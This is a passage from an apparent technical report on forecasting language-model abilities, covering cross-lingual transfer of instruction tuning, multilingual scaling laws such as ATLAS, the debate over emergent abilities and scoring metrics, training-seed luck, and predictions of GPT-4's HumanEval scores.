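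The overlap is also hard to measure. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, returned to these results using a score that divides the number of features active in both versions of a text by the number active in either. If 30 features are active in both and 100 in at least one, the score is 0.3. They found that the score rose with the length of the text. One possible explanation they give is that stray activity, or activity unrelated to meaning, dominates the score. We can therefore be more confident that some features are shared than about the exact proportion.

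*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports evidence for the other half of the explanation, that separate machinery handles the language of the output. The researchers changed the language of a model's answers by altering a small set of features in its final layers. They also found that equivalent questions in different languages ran through consistent internal circuits, as the shared-machinery explanation would have predicted. Evidence that a trained model has shared features does not establish that instruction tuning acts mainly on them.

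### Models that learned only one language

A multilingual model could develop shared representations because the same parameters have to handle every language and the training text includes translations. Zhou and colleagues tested whether representations become similar even without shared parameters or translations. They compared nine models from the Goldfish family, each trained from scratch on text in a single language, giving 36 pairs of languages. Each model had 125 million parameters and about 1,000 megabytes of training text.

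They gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences. For each model, they computed how similar its representations of different sentences were to one another, then compared the two models' patterns of similarity. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the patterns match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores rotations, because two models could arrange the sentences in the same way along different axes.

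The score in the last layer averaged 0.78 for matching sentences from one standard set of translations. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one side so that no sentence was paired with its translation. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. The researchers also tested five larger models, with about a billion parameters each, that different research groups had built for different languages. The results were similar, at 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

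Similar patterns are only useful if one model's representations can be used in the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's representations into the other's, using about 4,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages. On sentences they had held back, the nearest match to the rotated representation was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

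They then transferred representations between models. The English model might read "The capital of France is" while the German model read the German for "The capital of Spain is". The researchers replaced the German model's representation of "Spain" with the English model's rotated representation of "France". In 85% of these tests, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital from the English prompt. Across five languages, the rate was 66–85%, compared with about 50% when they inserted random numbers instead and 76–98% when the representation came from the same model. The paper describes the successful cases as flipping the prediction, but it counts any rise in the probability of "Paris" as a success, even if "Madrid" remains the most likely answer.

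These results would mean much less if the "monolingual" models had seen a lot of English. A language classifier found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training collections. The absolute amount is more informative than the percentage, since GPT-2 picked up some French from an even smaller share of its training text. In 1,000 megabytes of text, 0.1% is one megabyte, a tenth of the French that GPT-2 saw. Models with only 5 or 10 megabytes of training text also scored above the shuffled baseline, and 0.1% of that would be a few pages of English. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, the 0.1% figure is only for English, and most of the 36 pairs don't include English. Zhou and colleagues accept that leftover foreign text may contribute a little.

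A more likely cause is that people who write in different languages describe much the same world. Next-token training on several languages would then only have to align internal representations that are already similar. Forecasters had some evidence for this before InstructGPT, because in 2020 Conneau and colleagues trained separate BERT models on different languages and then aligned their representations.

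### What carries over and what doesn't

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, found that even when a model knows both languages, whether a skill carries over depends on how developers tune the model. They tuned versions of Llama 2, a family of mostly English models that Meta released in 2023, only on English instructions and tested them in French, Portuguese and Russian.

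The results depended partly on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. When the researchers tuned all the parameters on 15,000 instructions, a learning rate of 0.00001 gave models that answered relevantly in the right language. At ten times that rate, the models answered in the wrong language more often and mixed languages within an answer. At a tenth of 0.00001, they learned too little to answer relevantly in some of the languages.

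The amount of data also mattered. With only 1,000 instructions, no learning rate worked well, and the model filled its Russian answers with made-up words. Its English scores stayed close to those of the other models, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed the problem. The "single natural task" reply is incomplete because English-only data can teach a model either to follow instructions or to follow instructions and write English, and the details of the tuning influence which it learns.

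Human raters scored even the best English-tuned model lower for helpfulness in the other languages, at an average of 1.35 out of 2, compared with 1.77 in English. Factual accuracy was the weakest point, at 1.46, while fluency, logic and use of the right language scored around 1.8. The model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in other languages. Adding translated instructions to the tuning data did not improve factual accuracy. The form of a helpful answer seems to carry over better than factual knowledge. The raters saw only 30 instructions per language. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may well have smaller gaps.

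A small amount of data in other languages can help a lot. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2, whose next-token training covered hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 instructions and answers into 11 languages, and tuned a separate copy of the model on each language and on English. Another model then compared each copy's answers in a language with those of the copy tuned on that language. A score of 50 means that the two did equally well, and zero means that the copy being scored lost every comparison. The copy tuned on Hindi had the lowest average, but still scored over 30 in nine of the other 11 languages. The copy tuned on English had the highest average.

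When the researchers replaced just 40 English examples with examples spread over the other 11 languages, scores in those languages improved substantially. In a similar experiment with fewer tuning languages, scores also improved in languages absent from the tuning data.

InstructGPT's data was "almost entirely English", but if other languages made up as much as 4% of its 13,000 demonstration prompts, that would be about 520 prompts, 13 times as many as Shaham and colleagues needed. The comparison is rough because PaLM 2's training data was much more multilingual than GPT-3's, and InstructGPT's non-English prompts may have been concentrated in a few languages. Still, those prompts may have contributed more to InstructGPT's surprising ability in other languages than their small share suggests.

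Shaham and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of the languages, or each language's share of the next-token training text, predicted how well instruction following would transfer between them. They found no significant correlation with either, though they tested similarity on only four Slavic languages. Zhou and colleagues studied a wider range of languages and found that differences in grammar predicted how similar two models' representations were (a rank correlation of −0.64). Similar representations may be necessary for transfer but not enough to predict its size.

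### Scaling laws for many languages

Once researchers knew about cross-lingual transfer, they could try to include it in their forecasts. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained over 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages. They grouped the languages into five families and fitted, for each family,

L = (E + A/N^a + B/D^b) × p^(−g)

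The part in brackets is Hoffmann and colleagues' law, with separate constants for each family. The variable p is the family's share of the training text, and g determines how much the loss rises as that share falls. When p is 1, the last factor equals 1. For Indic languages, which include Bengali, g is 0.140, so halving their share multiplies their loss by 2^0.140, or about 1.10.

He and colleagues fitted the law to the 80% of their results with the highest losses and predicted the rest. They show the close agreement in a plot and don't report an error figure, but their other results allow a rough check. They estimated the effect of p mainly from models trained on one or two families, and later trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on all five. The table compares the factor p^(−g) with the actual increase in that model's loss relative to a model trained on one family.

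| Family | Share of text | g | Predicted factor | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 28.1% | 0.065 | 1.086 | 1.095 |
| Romance | 26.5% | 0.078 | 1.109 | 1.100 |
| Slavic | 24.5% | 0.093 | 1.140 | 1.133 |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 0.115 | 1.264 | 1.248 |
| Indic | 7.9% | 0.140 | 1.427 | 1.405 |

All five predicted losses are within 2% of the actual values. That is good for a new mixture of languages, though a 2% error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

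The law leaves out transfer between language families. It assumes that a family's loss depends only on that family's share of the training text, so replacing Spanish text with Japanese would not change the prediction for Chinese. If a family has no training text, p is zero and the predicted loss is infinite. He et al. acknowledge that real models would do better, because some knowledge carries over between families, but say that this is hard to quantify. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) adds that the law gives no separate predictions for individual languages, and proposes a replacement that does and that accounts for transfer between any of them.

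Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, had already included transfer between languages explicitly. They carried out 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and over 400 training languages. Their law keeps the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' but replaces D, the amount of training text, with an effective amount:

D_eff = D_target + w1 × D1 + w2 × D2 + w3 × D3 + w_other × D_other

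D_target is the text in the language of interest. D1, D2 and D3 are the amounts in the three languages that appeared most often alongside it in the training mixtures, and D_other is everything else. Each weight w, which the researchers estimate from the data, gives the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. Suppose a model sees 10 billion tokens of Portuguese, 20 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.3, and 100 billion in other languages with a weight of 0.02. The effective amount of Portuguese is then 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 billion tokens. (These numbers are invented, and the full law also counts text for less when the model sees it repeatedly.)

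To test the law, Longpre and colleagues held back some of the runs and calculated R² for them:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A perfect forecast scores 1, always predicting the average loss scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The values below are averages over eight languages.

| Scaling law | Largest models | Runs with most text | New language mixtures |
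|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, without weights for three individual languages | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, complete | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

For the largest models, the 2024 law predicted losses less accurately than guessing the average would have, although it had fitted its original data well. Its R² was therefore negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean its errors were large, because R² also depends on how much the held-back losses vary. ATLAS predicted the same models' losses well, and its weights for individual languages helped most when the mixture of languages was new. This is evidence that the size of transfer's effect, at least on training loss, can be estimated in advance.

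Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 they compared, and transfer tended to be stronger between languages with the same script. But across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (the correlation was −0.11).

The average effect of adding languages was easier to describe. Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to raise its loss in each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Under another of the team's fitted laws, a developer needs a model 1.4 times larger and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language also improves the model in others.

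These laws forecast how well a model predicts text in a language, but Leike's question was about following instructions, which none of them predicts. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, the same pretrained model, with the same loss on Russian text, could end up giving useful Russian answers or made-up words depending on how it was tuned. A developer can now safely expect some transfer to any language a model knows well, but still has to tune the model and test it in that language to find out whether its answers will be accurate.

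## Why one task can jump while training loss falls smoothly

PaLM translated Bengali well enough to be useful, although a much smaller model trained on similar text had scored close to zero. Researchers have found many tasks like this, on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well, even though the training loss of the same models falls smoothly. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each proposed cause has different implications for forecasting.

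### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size or training compute increases, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

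One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters got almost every answer wrong, although the largest of them was trained with about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. The next larger version, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained with 2.3 × 10^22 operations, scored well above zero.

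Another example is Word in Context, a task in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with 3 to 6 × 10^23 operations, scored no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. But PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat chance once it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, so the developers were wrong to blame the design for GPT-3's flat results.

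Wei and colleagues also sorted by hand the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many researchers. According to the lists in their appendix, scores improved smoothly with scale on 58 tasks, 67 tasks were emergent, and no model beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 didn't fit any of these groups, for example because the results were too noisy or larger models did worse. No type of task was clearly more likely to be emergent. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples, but the share of arithmetic tasks that were emergent was fairly low.

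The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the model. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 passed the arithmetic test, but Google's 29-billion-parameter LaMDA failed it despite using almost the same compute. LaMDA passed only with about five times as much. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The scale at which a technique starts to help can also depend on the model. In an early experiment, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

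### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

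| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress, while counting only perfect answers shows almost none and then a steep rise. A small test set makes the contrast worse. If p is 0.5 and the test has 100 questions, the model has about a 90% chance of getting them all wrong, and a researcher who sees that score will probably record the ability as absent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore say that emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

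If a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is l, the model gives each token probability p = e^(−l), and its chance of producing a perfect ten-token answer is e^(−10l). Values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for p correspond to losses of 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11. The smooth fall in loss and the jump in the score can therefore be the same improvement measured in two ways.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. They replaced the share of exactly right answers with token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved gradually with size. The team also tested autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Nobody had claimed that these networks had emergent abilities, but the team deliberately chose a scoring rule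 that made their performance appear to jump. The ReFORM Reading Group (2026) at Stanford outlines this experiment in its slides on the paper.

The choice of metric does not fully explain these jumps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried scoring rules that give partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, and the jump remained under every rule. They called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer's later statement to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" is therefore too strong.

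But another of their results supports Schaeffer and colleagues. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among the small models whose scores were flat, so those models were getting better in a way the scores didn't show. On the three of these tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the score jumped, which the choice of scoring rule can't explain.

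A smoother score can also give credit to useless answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a sum can be one token away from correct and still be off by 7,000. For example, if a model adds 4,237 and 5,120 and answers 2,357 instead of 9,357, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the dispute as partly about what it means to master a task, not only about the mathematical form of the score.

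Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives several reasons why emergence matters, including that people can't easily predict it from the curves of smaller models and that developers trained the model only to predict the next word. Neither reason depends on whether something changes abruptly inside the model. Others have added that some important abilities are all or nothing. For example, a program with one wrong character may not run at all.

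The smoother quantity is useful to a forecaster only if someone can extrapolate it and say in advance when the exact score will rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper doesn't explain which scores will jump or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". This seems right for most tasks, but prediction is possible in principle. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who expected p to be between 0.88 and 0.92 could predict a score between 28% and 43%. That range is wide, but it excludes both failure and a near-perfect score.

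### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Multiple-choice tests need a different calculation, because the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of about 0.001, and a larger model gives each about 0.01. The loss on the right option has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, but the larger model still doesn't favor that option over the others, so its accuracy is still 25%. If an even larger model gives the right option 0.02 and each wrong one 0.01, the loss falls by only another 0.7, but the model now answers correctly.

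Wei and colleagues found this pattern in three BIG-Bench tasks. As the models grew, their loss on the right and wrong options fell together, and the two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Accuracy depends on the gap between these losses, which can stay at zero for a long time. A forecaster who tracked only the loss on the right option would therefore have seen smooth improvement and learned little about when accuracy would start to rise.

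In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether jumps disappear when the score reflects this gap. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted each model's score on 12 benchmarks against its training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

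On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Two were MMLU and C-Eval, a similar multiple-choice test in Chinese. The other two were English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues were surprised that such different tests had the same threshold. They suggest the cause is that these four are harder than the rest, not the multiple-choice format, since the reading tests among the other eight use that format too.

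They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct choice, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and found the same threshold. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower is better. If a model ignores the question and gives all four options 0.25, it scores

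(1 − 0.25)^2 + 3 × (0 − 0.25)^2 = 0.75

A model that ignores the question and is always certain that the answer is A is right a quarter of the time, for a score of 0, and wrong the rest of the time, for a score of 2. Its average is 1.5. If it instead gave all four answers equal probability, its Brier score would halve to 0.75, though it would have learned nothing about the questions. In Du and colleagues' results, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached about 2.2.

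Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest model in that comparison scored better than a model that gives every answer equal probability. Their reply depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their numbers, so it is less secure than the results of Du and colleagues' own experiments.

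The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Du and colleagues' models improve gradually once their loss falls below about 2.2, so the curve bends sharply at that point but does not jump. Someone who tested only a few model sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last, would still see a jump.

Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher training loss and present in models with a lower one. A forecaster could then use a prediction of loss to predict the ability, but only with a known threshold, and nobody can find the threshold from the flat part of the performance curve. The threshold of 2.2 is also of little use to other developers, because the same loss means something different for a model that divides text into tokens differently or is measured on different text. Du and colleagues also warn that larger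 models may not reach any new thresholds.

Such corners may appear because some problems need a minimum number of layers. Wei and colleagues suggested that reasoning in a certain number of steps might need at least about as many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a very strong argument against the mirage claim. The result does refute the claim that every jump comes from scoring, but nobody knows the minimum for ordinary tasks such as exam questions.

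### Tasks without a usable trend

Many tasks neither improve smoothly nor jump. When Lourie, Hu and Cho judged that 18 of 46 tasks (39%) scaled predictably, they meant that the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's error on a fixed sample of text and a, b and c are constants. A forecaster can fit this formula to small models and extend it to a larger one.

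Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five patterns. On some tasks, the score stayed flat and then rose steeply, as in Wei and colleagues' examples. On others, models with a lower loss did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. Some tasks had scores that changed direction as loss fell, some had a trend too noisy to be much use to a forecaster, and some had no trend. A jump was therefore only one of several ways a forecast from small models could fail.

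The same task can also show different patterns in different tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one group's results and an up-and-down pattern in the other's. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too small a range of losses. The trend was visible in the other group's results, which covered a wider range.

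The conclusion can even depend on which text researchers use to measure a model's loss. One of the two groups had trained some models on C4, a large collection of web text, and others on another collection, RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues plotted these models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their loss on a sample of C4. At the same loss, the RedPajama models scored higher. When they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher at the same loss.

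The researchers caution that they used results from only two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also say that their findings apply to current practice, and that better methods of measuring and fitting may make downstream scores easier to predict. They compare this to neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable and later became routine.

The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 tasks may look irregular only because the models tested on them were too small or too similar, so we can't treat 39% as the share of all tasks that anyone could ever predict. Still, Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they sorted BIG-Bench tasks using other models and a looser criterion. Scores improved smoothly on 58 of 210 tasks, or 28%. A forecaster who assumes without checking that a particular task will follow a smooth curve will probably be wrong.

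### Luck in training

Training is expensive, so researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a curve through the results. A different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, might produce a different curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this variation explains many jumps. For some skills, the scores of repeated runs form two clusters, one for runs in which the model learned the skill and one for runs in which it didn't.

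The researchers first trained small transformers to add. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40, so they had to learn a method that also works for longer numbers. To make this possible, the researchers had the models write each sum backwards, with hints marking each digit's position. They trained 200 models of each size, differing only in their random seeds.

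Models with a single layer could perfectly add numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but none learned to add longer numbers, however wide the model was. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or, in another series of experiments, two attention heads per layer, though most runs at first still failed. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually. The most common result, which a researcher with a single run is most likely to see, jumped from low to high at a size well above the smallest at which any run succeeded.

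Zhao and colleagues then checked whether exact scoring had created the two clusters. They took the model's loss on the token it predicted worst in each test problem and averaged these losses. This measure changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, but the runs still formed two clusters.

A gradual change in the odds of success can look like a jump. Suppose there are four sizes of model, and that a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 0.

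| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Score of any single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2 | 16% | 0 or 80% |
| Second | 0.4 | 32% | 0 or 80% |
| Third | 0.6 | 48% | 0 or 80% |
| Largest | 0.8 | 64% | 0 or 80% |

The average score rises by 16 points with each size, but a researcher who trains one model of each size never sees this. The chance that the first two models fail and the last two succeed is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 23%. If we include the cases where the change comes one size earlier or later, the chance of a single clean jump from 0 to 80% is 54%. The scores have a 39% chance of dropping at least once as size increases, and an 8% chance of all being the same. Of four research groups using the same method, two could therefore report an emergent ability at different sizes, a third an irregular trend, and a fourth no trend. Zhao and colleagues likewise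 attribute some of the up-and-down curves in BIG-Bench to luck.

They found real examples of this in a counting task, for which they trained 250 models of each size. As the models grew, scores rose almost in a straight line with one seed but jumped with another, even though the data and training settings were the same. Models of different sizes are no more alike when they share a seed, because their starting weights have no meaningful relation to one another. A curve for one seed is therefore a series of separate random draws.

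Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times at each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, the models formed two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or more.

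Guessing earns 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer with one of the four letters, not in whether it knew any law or astronomy. Some models in the higher cluster had also recovered part of their earlier knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn a test's format in an all-or-nothing way, but weaker evidence that they acquire knowledge that way. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned the format every time from the 10% mixture.

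As in the addition task, the clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. But training loss across the 80 runs had a distribution with a single smooth peak, so even a forecaster who knew each model's exact training loss could not have told which models could answer the questions.

This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose models had the same scores whenever they had the same training loss. The results may differ because luck matters most near a threshold, where some runs succeed and others fail, and matters more for narrow skills. Using the right format is a narrow skill, but a model without it gets every MMLU question wrong. Nobody has trained a large model hundreds of times, so we don't know how common such bottlenecks are at that scale.

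### What changes inside a model when a skill appears

While Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at 154 points during training. Five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each came in ten versions trained with different random seeds.

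In one test, the model reads a sequence that runs from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and has to predict the 9. With 160 million or 410 million parameters, all ten models could do this by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones never learned it. The models that learned it started to succeed at very different points in training, though larger ones started earlier on average. In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Exact scoring can't have produced the jump, because the measure is a probability and not a right-or-wrong score.

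The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each token takes information from. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads into the last saved copy that had failed the task, that copy recovered most of the difference. They found much the same in three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Most of these experiments used one prompt per task, but the researchers report that the findings also hold with several.

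A simpler experiment suggests why models learn such patterns suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of 16 random bits (zeros and ones) followed by 16 more bits. Each of the later bits depended on three particular random bits, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1, and 0 otherwise. To predict a later bit, the model has to find the right three out of 560 possible sets. Finding only two of them doesn't lower the loss, because the third can still change the answer, so the model can't do better than a coin toss.

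The model's loss on each bit therefore stayed flat and then dropped. With different seeds, the models learned the 16 rules in different orders and at different times. When the researchers steered attention towards the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once, which suggests that finding those bits was the hard part.

This also suggests how training loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. The experiments had only 16 rules, so each drop is visible in the total loss. A language model can lower its loss by learning any of an enormous number of skills, most of which affect only a small share of the tokens. By the rough calculation for PaLM, even the whole skill of translation lowered the training loss by only about 0.002. Many drops of that size, scattered over training, would look like a smooth curve. The experiments don't prove that the loss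 of large models falls this way, but they do show that total loss can fall smoothly even when each skill is learned suddenly.

### Forecasting a single named task

If scoring causes the jump, a forecaster should first predict the smooth quantity, then convert it into a score. The conversion requires knowing how long the answers are and whether partly correct answers count. In the ten-token example, an error of 0.02 in p barely changes the score when p is near 0.5, but changes it by seven or eight points when p is near 0.9. On multiple-choice tests, the forecaster also has to predict how much probability the model will give to the wrong options. Some methods for predicting scores from compute use such intermediate steps.

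This doesn't help much if the task has a real threshold that no model has reached yet. Forecasters then can't tell from a score at chance whether the next model will succeed or the next five will fail. They can at least avoid the mistake GPT-3's developers made with Word in Context, when they treated a flat curve as evidence that larger models of the same design would fail too.

Before forecasting performance on an irregular task, a forecaster should test small models with the same questions, prompts and number of answer choices as the final test, over a wide enough range of losses to show a trend. If there is no clear trend, extending a fitted curve gives a precise number with little evidence behind it, and a wide range of predicted scores is more honest.

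When luck decides whether a model learns the skill, a forecast should give the probability of success and the likely score of a successful run. For the largest model in the invented example, that would be an 80% chance of scoring 80%. The average, 64%, is a score that no run would get. One result can't show whether the 80% probability was right, so judging such a forecaster requires many forecasts. Estimating the probability requires repeated runs, and even with ten runs per model size, the estimate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points when the true chance is 40%.

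The same kind of luck does much less harm to a forecast of an average over many tasks. At the third size in the example, the score on one task has a standard deviation of 39 points. The average over 100 such tasks would have a standard deviation of only 4 points if the model's luck on each task were independent. It probably isn't fully independent, because several tasks can depend on the same attention pattern or answer format, and a model that fails to learn it will do badly on all of them.

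## How far scores can be predicted from size and compute

An average score over many tasks is easier to predict than a score on a single task, but how much easier depends on whether the forecast errors on different tasks are independent.

### What averaging does to forecast errors

Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's scores on n tasks. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, each has a standard deviation of s points, and any two of them have a correlation of r. The standard deviation of the error in the average is then

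s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If the typical error on each of 100 tasks (s) is 10 points and the errors are independent (r = 0), the typical error in the average is 1 point. If r is 0.3, it is about 5.5 points. The table gives the typical error in the average for other cases, also with s at 10 points.

| Correlation between errors | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
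| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding tasks soon stops helping unless the errors are independent. Each error can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all the tasks and a part specific to one task. When r is 0.3, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points and the separate part about 8.4. Averaging over more tasks cancels more of the separate parts but doesn't reduce the shared part.

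In the bottom row, every forecast is off by the same amount in the same direction, so the average is no easier to predict than a single task. An average can also be harder to predict than some of the tasks in it, such as one on which every recent model scores close to 100%.

Forecast errors on different AI tasks are probably correlated, because a forecaster usually bases all the predictions on the same estimate of compute or loss. If the developer uses better training data than the forecaster assumed, many scores will come out higher than predicted.

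Scores on different benchmarks also rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One sum, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that three sums accounted for about 95% of the variation on a different set of benchmarks, and that only the first clearly increased with training compute.

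Scores can be correlated across tasks without the forecast errors being correlated. A forecaster who correctly predicts the general level of ability has accounted for most of what the scores have in common, and the remaining errors may be close to independent. But the forecaster will get the general level wrong if a developer changes the training data or finds a better method, and adding more tasks won't fix that.

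### GPT-4's coding scores

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's test scores as well as its loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the loss on its internal code using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

The company also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions. Here the small models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

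−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and a and k are constants estimated from the small models. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, using only information it had before training began.

OpenAI's formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rates, which doesn't determine the ordinary score, the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30% each, but their average pass rate is 50% rather than 30%. An accurate forecast of the average logarithm is therefore not quite a forecast of GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

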